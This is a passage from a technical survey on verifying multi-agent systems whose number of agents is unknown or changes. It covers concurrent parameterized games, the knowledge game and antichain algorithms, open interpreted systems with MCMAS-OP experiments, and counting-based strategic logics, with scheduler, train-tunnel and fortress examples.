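*Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) can compare several runs, for example to state that one strategy does at least as well as another. A formula assigns each run a strategy for every agent, and the set of agents is again given in advance.

### The scheduler with any number of workers

In a parameterised version of the scheduler example, the scheduler is a concrete agent with the local states "ok" and "overflow". The workers come from a template with a single local state and the actions "submit" and "skip". The rule that more than eight jobs cause an overflow cannot be written down directly. If three of ten workers submit, the scheduler faces the set {submit, skip}, and if nine of them submit, it faces the same set. The modeler has to choose one outcome for both cases:

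| Next state if the scheduler serves and anyone submits | ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow with 1 to 8 workers | With 9 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| ok | true, correctly | true, wrongly |
| overflow | false, wrongly | false, correctly |

The optimistic choice is dangerous, because the engineer would obtain a proof of safety for every number of workers.

The modeler could avoid this by letting workers submit one at a time while the scheduler counts the submissions in its local state. A worker that has submitted must then wait for the round to end so that it cannot submit twice. But only one worker at a time can enter this waiting state, and a worker that enters it does not return to its initial state at the next step. The waiting state is therefore neither a resource state nor a non-resource state, so the model falls outside the decidable class.

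The method of Felli and colleagues can express the limit because an unsafe condition may mention several different agents. The modeler would define an overflow as nine different workers being in the state "submitting" at the same time, and would fix the scheduler's program as "always serve". The search would then find that an overflow is possible.

Another option is a shared counter, as in Roupin's networks of identical processes. Such a counter can act as a semaphore, which makes a process wait when no permits are left. With eight permits, the ninth worker would have to wait, which would prevent the overflow. Roupin shows that whether some process can reach a given state is undecidable in general, but can be decided in polynomial time if there is only one counter or if processes cannot test for zero. These results assume that all counters start at zero. Without tests for zero, even a starting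 value of one can make the problem harder, because it lets one process set itself apart from the others.

PATL also cannot express a coalition of all the workers. A formula has a fixed number of variables, so it can express that any two workers, or any nine, can force an overflow, but not that all workers together can do so however many there are. PATL cannot express the group "a and its descendants" for the same reason, and also because agents generated from a template have no parents.

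Finally, each game S(n) has n agents throughout, so no game in the family represents one worker turning into 16. Idle agents can partly make up for this, because a worker that does nothing at first looks to the scheduler like one that does not exist yet. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest that systems of unlimited size can also represent agents that enter and leave.

A guarantee for every constant number of workers can then also cover growth. The scheduler has only finitely many memoryless strategies, so at least one must work for infinitely many numbers of workers. If workers can idle unnoticed, a strategy that works against many workers also works against fewer, so that strategy works for any number, and the scheduler does not need to know how many workers are active. The model is still imprecise about creation, because transitions do not depend on how many agents perform an action, so a single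 "create" could wake any number of idle workers.

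## Games against an unknown number of opponents

Parameterised ATL evaluates a formula separately for each number of agents, so a coalition may use one strategy against three opponents and a different one against four. But an agent that faces an unknown number of copies needs a single strategy that works for every number, although it may learn something about the number as the game goes on. *Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar, 2019) introduced games of this kind, in which one player, Eve, has to reach a target state without knowing in advance how many opponents she has.

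### Arenas with words on their edges

In a game with k players, a joint move is a list of k actions. If the players are numbered, this list is a word of k letters, in which the first letter is player 1's action, the second is player 2's, and so on. A parameterized arena is a finite graph whose edges carry sets of such words. It consists of:

- a finite set V of states;
- a finite set Σ of actions;
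- a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each state and each word of two or more letters.

The words that lead from one state to another must form a regular language, one that a finite automaton can recognize. For example, the label ab⁺ covers every joint move in which player 1 plays a and all the others play b, however many there are. *Verification and Synthesis of Parameterized Concurrent Systems* (Majumdar, 2021) models a server with any number of clients, each of which plays r to send a request and ⊥ otherwise. The label ⊥\*r⊥\* covers the joint moves in which exactly one client sends a request.

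Regular languages can express counts up to a fixed limit, which the action sets of parameterised ATL cannot do. The scheduler's overflow rule can therefore be written as an edge label, the set of all words in which "submit" occurs at least nine times.

A simpler arena, whose edges carry only Eve's action and a number of opponents, is enough to decide whether Eve can win. For each pair of states v and v′ and each action a, the set ∇(v, a, v′) contains the numbers k for which k opponents can bring about v′ when Eve plays a in v. The conversion takes all the words from v to v′ that start with a, deletes the first letter and keeps only the lengths. For example, the label a(aa)⁺ becomes "Eve plays a against an even number of opponents". The conversion takes polynomial time. It does not change whether Eve can win, because she has to succeed against every combination of actions her opponents might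 choose.

### How Eve learns the number

In one of Bertrand and colleagues' examples, Eve starts in v₀ and has to reach v₄:

| State | Eve's action | Next state with one opponent | Next state with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | a | v₁ | v₂ |
| v₁ or v₂ | a | v₃ | v₃ |
| v₃ | a | v₄ | v₅ |
| v₃ | b | v₅ | v₄ |

Eve can win by choosing her action in v₃ according to the first step. If the game goes through v₁, she has one opponent and plays a in v₃. If it goes through v₂, she has more than one and plays b. She has to remember the first step, so no memoryless strategy wins.

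If the game starts in v₃ instead, Eve cannot win. The ATL formula ⟨⟨Eve⟩⟩F v₄ is true in v₃ for every fixed number of opponents, but the strategy that makes it true depends on that number, which Eve has had no chance to learn.

Bertrand and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary game between two players, Eve and Adam, which they call the knowledge game. A position (v, K) contains the current state v and the set K of numbers that are still possible. It proceeds as follows:

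1. The game starts with K = {1, 2, 3, …}.
2. Eve chooses an action a.
3. Adam, who represents all the opponents, chooses a next state v′ that at least one number in K allows.
4. The new set is K ∩ ∇(v, a, v′), which keeps only the numbers compatible with v′.

In the example, K becomes {1} if the game reaches v₁ and {2, 3, …} if it reaches v₂. Eve has a winning strategy in the original game if and only if she has one in the knowledge game. The knowledge game is finite, but it can be exponentially larger than the arena. In one family of arenas, Eve can rule out the numbers 1 to n in any order, so the knowledge game has a separate position for each of about 2ⁿ sets.

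How hard it is to decide whether Eve can win depends on the sets of numbers on the edges and on whether the arena is deterministic, meaning that Eve's action and the number of opponents fix the next state.

| Sets of numbers on the edges | Deterministic arena | Nondeterministic arena |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | P-complete | P-complete |
| Finite unions of intervals | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
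| Semilinear sets, which are eventually periodic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For arenas with regular languages on the edges, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof encodes the truth values of a formula's variables in what Eve knows about the number of opponents. Each variable i has two numbers, 2i − 1 and 2i, and setting the variable rules out one of them. Eve must later choose actions that fit the remaining numbers, which she can do only if the formula is true.

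### The antichain algorithm

If Eve can win from a state when she knows that the number of opponents lies in a set K, she can also win when she knows that it lies in a subset of K. An algorithm therefore only has to store the largest winning sets for each state. These sets form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another. Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2025), in *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games*, compute them backward from the target, much as the ATL algorithm computes predecessors.

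In the paper's example, Eve has two actions in the state v. Action c reaches the target if she has at least three opponents and loses otherwise. Action a lets the opponents choose between the states x₁ and x₂. From x₁, Eve reaches the target if she has exactly one opponent, and otherwise she returns to v. From x₂, she reaches the target if she has exactly two opponents.

The algorithm first finds that Eve wins from v if she knows there are at least three opponents. She therefore wins from x₁ if she knows there are not exactly two, because she succeeds immediately against one opponent and after returning to v against three or more. Likewise, she wins from x₂ if she knows there is not exactly one opponent. Since the opponents choose between x₁ and x₂, action a is sure to work only when both conditions hold, which again requires at least three opponents. This adds nothing new for v, so the computation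 stops. The result shows what Eve needs to know in each state, whereas the 2019 algorithm only decides whether she can win from one given starting state.

Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2026) tested the 2019 algorithm and two antichain algorithms on families of games that grow with a parameter n. The table gives some of the running times for the faster antichain algorithm, with a limit of five minutes per game.

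| Type of game | n | 2019 algorithm | Antichain algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, Eve cannot win | 10 | 109 s | 0.07 s |
| Deterministic, Eve cannot win | 15 | over 300 s | 67 s |
| Deterministic, Eve can win | 15 | under 0.001 s | 66 s |
| Nondeterministic, Eve cannot win | 15 | over 300 s | 0.04 s |

The older algorithm is very fast when it finds a winning strategy early. For n = 10, it examined only 31 smaller games in a deterministic family that Eve can win, but 19,728,201 in one that she can't. It also used less memory. But on games built from random logical formulas with seven variables, it always ran out of time, while both antichain algorithms solved every game.

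### Players who cooperate without knowing their number

In a second kind of game, all the players are on the same side. Each knows its own number i, and so knows that there are at least i players, but none knows the total k. A coalition strategy assigns each history an infinite word, with one letter for each player who might exist. If there are k players, only the first k letters are used.

Lapointe (2023) explains a small example in *Synthesizing coalition strategies in parameterized concurrent games*. From the initial state, the game moves to the target if only the last player plays b (a word of the form a\*b). It returns to the initial state if exactly one player, other than the last, plays b (a\*ba⁺). Any other word leads to a loss.

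In the first round, player 1 must play b, because it may be the only player and the word "a" would lose. Everyone else must play a, since a second b would also lose. The joint move is baaa…, written ba^ω. If the game is not over afterwards, there are at least two players. They could safely repeat ba^ω, but to make progress player 2 has to play b, which gives aba^ω. The next move is a²ba^ω, and so on.

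| Round | Joint move | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ba^ω | b: target | ba: repeat | baa: repeat | baaa: repeat |
| 2 | aba^ω | – | ab: target | aba: repeat | abaa: repeat |
| 3 | a²ba^ω | – | – | aab: target | aaba: repeat |
| 4 | a³ba^ω | – | – | – | aaab: target |

With k players, the game returns to the initial state k − 1 times and reaches the target in round k. No strategy is faster. If the b came from a player whose number is higher than the smallest total still possible, a group of that smallest size would play only a's and lose. Each round can therefore finish the game for at most one new total, in increasing order.

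Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) study coalitions that have to stay within a set of safe states forever. They prove that an algorithm can decide in exponential space whether a safe coalition strategy exists, and can construct one if it does. They also prove that the decision problem is PSPACE-hard.

The algorithm unfolds the arena into a tree and stops each branch when a state repeats. This is enough for safety because the players can repeat what they did on their first visit to that state. An automaton then reads the strategy one player at a time, with each player's actions at all nodes of the tree read together, and checks whether the strategy is safe for every possible number of players.

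The strategy may need exponential memory. In one family of arenas, the players first learn which of the first n primes divide the number of players. They later have to act on what they learned about each prime, so they must distinguish 2ⁿ histories. The tree method does not work for reaching a target, because in Lapointe's example the players have to do something different each time they return to the initial state.

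### Population games

Lapointe's algorithm for coalitions that must reach a target covers arenas with three states: an initial state, a target and a losing state. It also requires that the automaton for the edge labels have no cycles except self-loops. The problem is then in NEXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

*Reach together* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction on cycles. In its population games, the players choose an infinite word in every round, and a finite automaton reads it. The label of the automaton's k-th transition determines whether a group of k players wins, loses or continues. Deciding whether some sequence of words wins for every k is PSPACE-complete.

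The order in which a strategy must handle the possible total numbers of players can be less obvious than in Lapointe's example. In another game, one kind of move wins for 1, 4, 7, 10, … players. A second kind wins for k players, but is safe only if the game would already be over for k + 2. The strategy must therefore win first for seven players, then for five, then for three. If the two step sizes, here 3 and 2, have a common divisor greater than 1, there are totals for which the players can never win.

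The proof represents a strategy as an infinite grid with a row for each round and a column for each player. If a winning strategy exists, there is also one whose columns consist of a finite beginning and then a block that repeats regularly. These two parts have finitely many possible summaries, so the algorithm can search through them for suitable ones. Bertrand and colleagues describe the problem of reaching a target together as open for arenas with more than three states.

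### When an opponent copies itself

An agent that can be copied often can't know how many copies it faces. These games model this uncertainty, which is an important effect of copying, while ATL-based methods do not treat the number of copies as something to be learned. But in a parameterized arena the number, k, is chosen before the first move and never changes, so a history is possible only if a single value of k allows all of its steps.

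The knowledge game updates K to K ∩ ∇(v, a, v′), which is correct only if a number of opponents ruled out earlier remains impossible. Suppose that in the first example Eve has one opponent, which copies itself after the game has reached v₁. Eve has correctly inferred that K = {1}, but by the time the game reaches v₃ she has two opponents. If she plays a, she reaches v₅ and loses. Playing b doesn't guarantee a win either, because the opponent might not have copied itself. Eve therefore has no winning strategy from v₀ if copying is possible, although she has one according to the knowledge game.

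The inference on the other path remains valid. If Eve has seen v₂, she knows there are at least two opponents, and further copies can't change that. In general, a lower limit on the number of opponents stays true after agents copy themselves, but an upper limit, an exact number or a parity may not. If agents can also stop running, lower limits may become false too.

A modeler could correct for copying by adding all larger numbers to K after each step. If the edges are labeled only with finite unions of intervals, the number of possible sets stays finite, so the usual algorithms for two players still apply. But this correction can't replace information that Eve needs and can no longer have. In the scheduler example, the scheduler is safe only if it knows that there are at most eight workers, and adding all larger numbers to K removes that upper limit.

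Coalition strategies can also fail when the number of players changes during play. Suppose two players follow the strategy from Lapointe's example and a new player joins at the end of the line after every round. The joint moves are then ba, aba, aaba and so on, and the game keeps returning to the initial state forever. If there are three players and the third stops after round 2, the remaining two play aa in round 3 and lose. A copy that keeps the original's number can also cause a loss. If player 2 copies itself after round 1 and both instances act as player 2, the next joint move is abb, which loses because it contains two b's.

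Both kinds of game also fix who is on whose side. Either everyone except Eve is an opponent, or all the players cooperate, so neither kind covers an agent and its descendants playing against an unknown number of others. Lapointe lists as future work games in which the agents are not all on the same team.

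## Systems whose agents join and leave during a run

In an open multi-agent system, agents may join and leave while the system is running. Common examples are auctions, where bidders come and go, and networks of household devices that lose and regain their connection. Jamroga and colleagues note that "open system" traditionally meant just a process coupled with an environment, a notion they find disappointing given today's distributed systems. The two main frameworks for verifying systems with changing membership have formulas for what happens on a system's runs and what its agents know, but they do not extend ATL.

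### Knowledge of the agents present

In ordinary logics of knowledge, every agent a on a fixed list has its own operator Kₐ, and Kₐφ means that a knows φ. "Everyone knows φ" is then a conjunction with one part per agent, so a system with one more agent needs a different formula. Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio (2015), in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, let the index of the operator be a variable. The formula ∀z K_z φ means that all agents present at that moment know φ, whoever they are. They use an auction as an example:

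AG ∀x (Good(x) → ∃y AF ∀z K_z Price(y, x)).

AG means "always, on every run" and AF means "eventually, on every run". The formula requires every good x to have a price y that everyone attending will know at some later moment. "Everyone attending" means the bidders present at that later moment, including any who arrived late and excluding any who have left.

The model has finitely many types of agents and a possibly infinite supply of names for each type. An agent's local state is a small relational database, and its type determines which tables the database has and which actions the agent can take. A global state contains the local states of the agents present, whose number is always finite but can differ from state to state. At each step, each agent present chooses an action, and the transition function gives the possible next states, which may contain more or fewer agents.

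An agent a knows φ, written Kₐφ, if φ is true in every reachable state in which the agent is present and has the same local state. These states may contain different numbers of agents, so an agent generally doesn't know how many others there are. If the agent is absent, there are no such states, so Kₐφ is true for every φ, even a contradiction. The quantifier ∀z ranges only over agents that are present, but a variable can still refer to an agent that no longer exists, as Belardinelli (2015) notes in *On the Formal Verification of Open Multi-agent Systems*.

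### A finite model for a limited number present

Because the supply of names is infinite, such a system usually has infinitely many states, and model checking is undecidable in general. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a finite model is enough if no reachable state contains more than b individuals, counting both agents and data items. The proof also requires uniformity, meaning that the system's behavior depends on how individuals are related and not on their names. For example, if a newcomer called c can join in some state, then a newcomer called d can join there in the same way. The names of agents that have left can therefore be reused, so a finite stock of names can replace the infinite one.

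The stock must be large enough to describe a whole step, with up to b individuals before it and b after it. The theorem asks for

2b + (names in the formula) + max(variables in the formula, b · p)

names, where p is the largest number of parameters that any action takes. With at most eight individuals, one parameter per action and a formula with three variables and no names, that makes 16 + 0 + 8 = 24. The formula is true in the original system exactly if it is true in the finite model.

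The limit applies to each state, not to the whole run, so infinitely many agents may take part over time. A system that forever replaces one worker with another has infinitely many agents, but never more than two at once. In the earlier example, FirmHive's tree can hold at most 156 agents, so a system like it would also satisfy a limit if its agents stored a limited amount of data.

The theorem guarantees that a finite model exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. Belardinelli and colleagues leave this to future work and call it a major challenge. Belardinelli also lists checking whether a system has any limit b as an open task. The finite model can also be enormous. A single table of links between 156 agents has 24,336 possible entries, and so 2²⁴³³⁶ possible contents.

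### Open interpreted systems

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) uses simpler agents and gives algorithms that run on a computer. An open interpreted system has an agent template and a labelling function much like those of a parameterised game structure. The template has a single initial state, ι. The system also has an environment with its own states, actions and transition function.

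An agent's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the other agents perform. Kouvaros and colleagues note that the next state could also depend on how many agents perform an action, counted up to a fixed number, and that a system could have several templates, but they leave both out for simplicity.

Each run starts with the environment alone. There are three kinds of steps:

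- In a joint action, the environment and all agents present act at once, and nobody joins or leaves.
- In a joining step, one new agent appears in state ι, and everything else stays the same.
- In a leaving step, one agent disappears, and everything else stays the same.

Agents can join or leave in every state, and no action causes or prevents this. Each new agent is identified by a positive integer that no agent has had before on the same run. The proposition (p, 7) therefore refers to the same agent throughout a run, which would not be guaranteed if a new agent could take the number of one that had left.

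The specification language is a version of CTL with knowledge operators. All quantifiers over agents are universal and stand at the front, temporal operators refer to all runs, "not" may stand only directly before a proposition, and there is no operator for "next". For trains that share a tunnel, one can write

∀i ∀j AG((in_tunnel, i) → K_i ¬(in_tunnel, j)),

which means that a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is there.

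The variables i and j stand for different positive integers, including those that no agent has received yet. The proposition (alive, i) is true exactly when agent i is present. While agent i is absent, all other propositions about it are false, and so is every formula K_i φ. An absent agent therefore knows nothing in this logic, whereas it knows everything in the logic of Belardinelli and colleagues.

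Promises to an individual agent are harder to keep in an open system. One of the paper's sample specifications concerns drones that form a pattern:

∀i AG((alive, i) → K_i AF (in_position, i)).

As written, this formula is false unless drones are already in position when they join, because a drone may leave before it gets there. A more useful requirement would be that each drone eventually reaches its position or leaves, AF((in_position, i) ∨ ¬(alive, i)).

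### Why verification is undecidable in general

No algorithm can decide, for every open interpreted system, whether it satisfies a given formula. Kouvaros and colleagues prove this with lossy counter machines, which are programs with counters like those in Roupin's account, except that the counters can also drop spontaneously.

Losses make some questions easier, as Mayr (1998) explains in *Lossy Counter Machines*. For example, an algorithm can decide whether such a machine can run forever from a given start. Any infinite run eventually returns to an earlier program state with every counter at least as high as before. The machine can then lose the excess, which restores the earlier counter values, and repeat the cycle forever, so the algorithm only has to look for such a repetition. An algorithm can also decide whether the machine can reach a given state.

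But no algorithm can decide whether there is any starting configuration from which the machine runs forever. Mayr's proof adds a counter for spare capacity. The program takes a unit from it before increasing any other counter and returns a unit after decreasing one. The total across all counters therefore never exceeds its starting value, and every spontaneous loss lowers it permanently. An infinite run contains only finitely many losses, so from some point on the machine works like a reliable one, for which the corresponding question is undecidable.

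An open system can simulate a lossy counter machine. Each agent stores one unit of one counter, and the environment stores the program state. To increase a counter, the environment acts together with an agent that stores nothing, waiting for one to join if necessary. When an agent that stores a unit leaves, its counter drops by one. In an initial phase, the environment raises the counters to arbitrary values and then jumps to an arbitrary program state. The formula to be checked expresses that the machine always halts from that point. A model-checking algorithm for open systems could therefore decide whether a lossy counter machine halts from every starting configuration, which no algorithm can do.

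This formula expresses a liveness property. Simple safety questions, such as whether nine workers can ever submit jobs at the same time, may well be decidable for all these systems. Since agents can leave at any moment, a larger group can always shrink and then do whatever the smaller group could. Mayr's algorithm for reachability relies on the same property of lossy counters.

### Waiting and dead states

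Kouvaros and colleagues identify a class for which the whole problem is decidable. In a collective system, an agent that performs an action can't tell whether others perform it too. Formally, the transition function t satisfies

t(l, a, X ∪ {a}, e) = t(l, a, X, e)

for every local state l, action a, set X of other agents' actions and environment action e. If three agents perform a, b and a, only the set {a, b} matters. Robots that form a common opinion from the signals around them can fit this description, but agents that share a lock cannot.

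To decide whether a collective system satisfies a formula, Kouvaros and colleagues turn it into one whose number of agents stays constant. They add two local states to the template, "wait" for agents that have not joined yet and "dead" for those that have left. All agents start in "wait". There they may do nothing or choose "join", which takes them to ι. From any ordinary state an agent can choose "leave", which takes it to "dead", and it stays there forever. A run of the open system in which two agents join then corresponds to a run of the new system with two agents:

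| Event | Open system | New system with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | no agents | wait, wait |
| Agent 1 joins | 1 in ι | ι, wait |
| Agent 1 moves to state l | 1 in l | l, wait |
| Agent 2 joins | 1 in l, 2 in ι | l, ι |
| Agent 1 leaves | 2 in ι | dead, ι |

The method is the same as that of reserve players, except that the number of places is not fixed. By the main theorem, the open system satisfies a formula if and only if the new system satisfies it for every fixed number of agents. The printed definition needs a small correction. It lets agents make ordinary moves only if all the others perform ordinary actions too, but waiting and dead agents perform a special idle action, so no agent could move while any agent was waiting or dead. The construction works if the transition function ignores idle actions.

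Kouvaros and colleagues exclude runs in which agents join infinitely often, because the correspondence gives such runs no counterpart with a fixed number of agents. Their framework therefore doesn't cover a system that replaces its workers forever. It can still describe systems that grow to any size, unlike the framework with a limit b, because it sets no upper limit across runs on the number of agents that join.

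In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give an algorithm for robot swarms that answers the remaining question about all fixed numbers. They wanted to find properties that appear only in sufficiently large groups. They point out that ten flying robots may keep a formation that breaks down when one more joins. For each formula, the algorithm computes a size such that the formula is either true for all larger swarms or false for all of them, so an engineer has to check only finitely many sizes. This threshold can depend on the formula, unlike a cutoff that works for every formula.

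### Interleaved systems

In an interleaved open system, each step involves a single kind of action: one agent acts alone, one agent acts together with the environment, or all agents and the environment act together. This class can represent a lock, because an agent and the environment can act as a pair. The proof with lossy counter machines still applies, so Kouvaros and colleagues offer a procedure that is always correct when it gives an answer but sometimes gives none:

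1. It adds the waiting and dead states and tries existing methods of parameterised verification on the result.
2. If they fail, it looks for a cutoff c for the original system without joining and leaving.
3. If it finds one and newcomers satisfy an additional condition, it checks the new system for every number of agents up to c.
4. Otherwise it stops without an answer.

The additional condition is necessary because a system can lose its cutoff when agents may join late. It requires that a newcomer in ι can only take part in the next action that all agents perform together. Each of these common actions must also be available in exactly one other local state and lead to the same next state from both. A newcomer therefore never blocks a common action, and after its first one it is in the same state as everyone else, so it adds no new behavior. Protocols with phases satisfy the condition if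 newcomers wait for the next phase, but a subagent that starts on its own task immediately violates it.

### Experiments with MCMAS-OP

Kouvaros and colleagues implemented both procedures in an open-source tool called MCMAS-OP, which Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes as an experimental model checker. They tested it on two small examples:

| | Robots on a track | Trains and a tunnel |
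|---|---|---|
| Class | collective | interleaved |
| Reachable states | 1.49 million | 45 |
| Time to build the model | 30 s | 0.0023 s |
| Memory | 199 MB | 31 MB |
| Properties that hold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The robots have the same imprecise sensors as in the earlier cutoff example, but the track has four positions. The robots should stop in the target region, position 2 or 3, and never enter position 4. MCMAS-OP confirmed that a robot in the target region stays there as long as it is alive, that a robot that has halted is in the region, and that every robot always knows that no other robot can ever enter position 4. As printed, the last formula is false at the start of every run, because no robot has joined yet and absent agents know nothing. It should apply only to robots that are present.

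For the trains, the tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel at once and that the light is red whenever a train is inside. The third property, that a red light always turns green again, failed. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that a train may leave the system while it is in the tunnel, and the light then stays red forever. An AI subagent that crashed while holding a lock could cause the same problem. Leaving may not be the only cause of the failure in the experiment, though, because in the version of the trains that the paper uses to introduce its model, a train may also wait in the tunnel forever, which would keep the light red even if no agent left.

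### Spawning as a special case of joining

The following comparison of joining and spawning, including its examples, does not come from the literature. In an open interpreted system, newcomers have no creator. But they can join at any moment, so they can join at exactly the moments when another agent would have created them.

Some systems let agents choose "create". If each child follows the template, starts in ι and appears in a separate step immediately after its parent's action, then every run of such a system with finitely many creations is also a run of the open system. In the open system, the child's arrival is an ordinary joining step, and an agent's stopping is a leaving step. Formulas in the specification language concern all runs, so a formula that is true in the open system is also true in the system with spawning. This includes claims about knowledge, because an agent knows φ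 if φ is true in all reachable states that look the same to it, and every state reachable with spawning is also reachable in the open system.

If a child appears in the same step as its parent's action, the open run passes through an extra state where the parent has acted but the child has not yet appeared. This doesn't affect a property that must hold in every state, but a claim that something eventually happens needs more care because it might be true only in the extra state.

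The converse inference fails because the open system also has runs on which agents appear that nobody created, so a counterexample may be spurious. Suppose the scheduler from the earlier example is an environment that always serves, and transitions can count to nine. Nine workers can then join and submit jobs in the same step, so the system can overflow. This overflow is a real danger if workers can multiply freely, but it cannot happen if a supervising program allows only eight.

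An engineer can remove some of the spurious runs. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest making newcomers perform a special joint action before they can take part. For instance, a newcomer could have to stay in ι until another agent chooses "create", while the environment admits the first agent. Collective systems allow this rule because the newcomer reacts to another agent's action. The population then grows only when an agent chooses "create", but a single "create" may still admit any number of waiting newcomers.

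A copy starts with the original's memory rather than in the initial state ι. The template can handle this with one starting action for each local state, which takes a newcomer from ι to the state the original is in. To prevent newcomers from starting with a memory that no existing agent has, the engineer can allow each starting action only if an agent in the corresponding local state chooses "copy" in the same step.

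Local states in an open interpreted system contain no identities, so they can't record who created whom. The databases of Belardinelli and colleagues can. Their transition function may add an agent when another agent performs a certain action, and a table Desc could list all pairs of an agent and one of its descendants. If r is the name of the original agent, the formula

AG(Stop → AF ∀y (Desc(r, y) → K_y Stop))

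means that after a stop order, there is always a later moment when all of r's descendants then present know about it. The group "r and its descendants", which no fixed coalition in ATL can name, is easy to refer to here. But the databases may contain only the names of agents that are present. If r stops first, all pairs with r disappear from the table, and the formula is then true even if none of the descendants has heard of the order.

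### Runs on which spawning never ends

Safety proofs remain sound when they exclude runs with infinitely many joining steps. If a run with endless spawning reaches an unsafe state, it has taken only finitely many steps by then and created only finitely many agents. The open system has another run that begins with the same steps but has no later joins, so verification would find the violation.

Liveness is different. Consider a service that gives priority to newcomers:

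- In ι, an agent's only action is "arrive", which takes it to the state "waiting".
- A waiting agent asks for service. It moves to "served" if no agent arrives in the same step, and otherwise keeps waiting.
- An agent that has been served does nothing more.

This is a collective system, and it satisfies the requirement that every waiting agent is eventually served or leaves. Each run has a last newcomer, and once it has arrived, the next joint action serves everyone still waiting. But if every newcomer creates another agent when it arrives, an agent arrives at every step and the first agent waits forever. The proof for the open system is correct, but it does not apply to this run because there is no last newcomer.

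Kouvaros and colleagues exclude runs in which agents keep joining forever, because a physical system can't have more participants than someone has built. This is convincing for drones, but a program can create new agents for as long as it runs. Although their number is finite at any time, the first agent may wait as long as the spawning continues. For such programs, a liveness proof shows only that the promised event occurs if spawning eventually stops. Belardinelli and colleagues' framework allows endless arrivals, but it can't handle this example either, because the number of waiting agents grows without limit.

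### Fixed programs instead of strategies

Neither framework has an operator like ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. An engineer can check that a scheduler which always serves avoids overflow, but can't check whether any possible scheduler could avoid it, or whether a group of workers could force an overflow. Kouvaros and colleagues mention strategic behavior as a possible extension, and logics that count agents combine strategic behavior with a changing number of agents.

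Adding the operator would also limit the argument about spawning. As with an environment player, a proof that a coalition succeeds against newcomers would still apply to the real system. A proof that a worker and its helpers cannot force an overflow would apply only if the model gave them at least as much power to create helpers as they have in reality. An open interpreted system gives them none, because no agent can make another one join.

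## Strategic ability counted in numbers of agents

*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) combines strategic ability with changing membership by replacing the agent names in ATL formulas with numbers of agents. For example, ⟨⟨4, 5⟩⟩G ¬captured means that four agents under common control, facing five others, can keep a fortress from ever being captured.

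In a homogeneous system, all agents have the same actions, and the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action. An election is homogeneous if only the number of votes for each option matters, and so is a print server that reacts to how many users send jobs at once. The system is also dynamic, meaning that the number of active agents can change from step to step.

### Counters and guards

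A homogeneous dynamic multi-agent system consists of:

- a stock of potential agents, which may be infinite, although only finitely many are present at any moment;
- a finite set of actions, plus an idle action that is available in every state;
- a counter for each action except the idle one, which gives the number of agents performing that action in the current step;
- a set of states, each labelled with the propositions true there;
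- a function that gives the actions available in each state, which are the same for all agents;
- a guard for each pair of states s and s′, which is the condition on the counters under which the system moves from s to s′.

In every state, each possible combination of counts satisfies exactly one guard, so the counts determine the next state.

Guards are formulas of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers with addition. A guard may contain 2x, which abbreviates x + x, but not the product of two counters. This restriction matters because an algorithm can decide whether any statement of Presburger arithmetic is true, but no algorithm can do this once variables can be multiplied.

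An open interpreted system reacts only to whether some agent performs an action, whereas a guard can require at least nine agents to perform it. Guards can also compare two counts, as in "more agents vote yes than no", which the regular languages of parameterized arenas can't express. Those languages can express that a count is even, but these guards can't because they may not contain quantifiers.

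Since no guard mentions the idle action, an idle agent has the same effect as one that does not exist. Idling can also be useful. In one of the paper's examples, the system moves to a desired state if more than three agents perform action 3 and at most ten agents are active in total. Seven controllable agents can ensure this against five others by having four perform action 3 and three idle. If all seven were active, the five opponents could bring the total to twelve.

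### Numbers in place of coalitions

The formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ψ means that C controllable agents have a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever N uncontrollable agents do. As in ATL, ψ contains one temporal operator. The strategy is memoryless and specifies, for each state, how many of the C agents perform each action. De Masellis and Goranko prove that two groups of the same size can always enforce the same things, so a formula doesn't need to identify the agents.

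Either number can also be a variable, y₁ for the controllable agents and y₂ for the uncontrollable ones, which can be quantified with "for some number" or "for every number". A quantified variable may appear only under an even number of negations.

Adding controllable agents never reduces what the group can enforce, because the extra agents can idle. Opponents can idle too, so a strategy that works against N opponents also works against fewer. The formula can therefore be read as a claim about at least C agents against at most N opponents.

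### A fortress with three entrances

In De Masellis and Goranko's main example, defenders hold a fortress with three entrances. Each day the two sides choose where to send their soldiers. Entrance i falls if it has fewer than mᵢ defenders, or if it has fewer than Mᵢ defenders and the attackers there outnumber them. The attackers capture the fortress if all three entrances fall at the same time, and it then stays captured. With xᵢ defenders and x̄ᵢ attackers at entrance i, the guard for capture is

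⋀ᵢ (xᵢ < mᵢ ∨ (xᵢ < Mᵢ ∧ xᵢ < x̄ᵢ)).

(The paper's informal description differs slightly, since it compares the attackers with mᵢ and not with the actual number of defenders.)

Suppose mᵢ = 2 and Mᵢ = 5 at every entrance. An entrance with fewer than two defenders then falls even if nobody attacks it, and an entrance with five never falls. The table shows how many attackers the defenders can withstand.

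| Defenders | Best deployment | Most attackers they can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | – | fortress falls even without attackers |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 0, 0 | any number |

With four defenders, the attackers need six soldiers, three at each of the two defended entrances. So ⟨⟨4, 5⟩⟩G ¬captured is true, but ⟨⟨4, 6⟩⟩G ¬captured is false. With five defenders, ∀y₂⟨⟨5, y₂⟩⟩G ¬captured is true.

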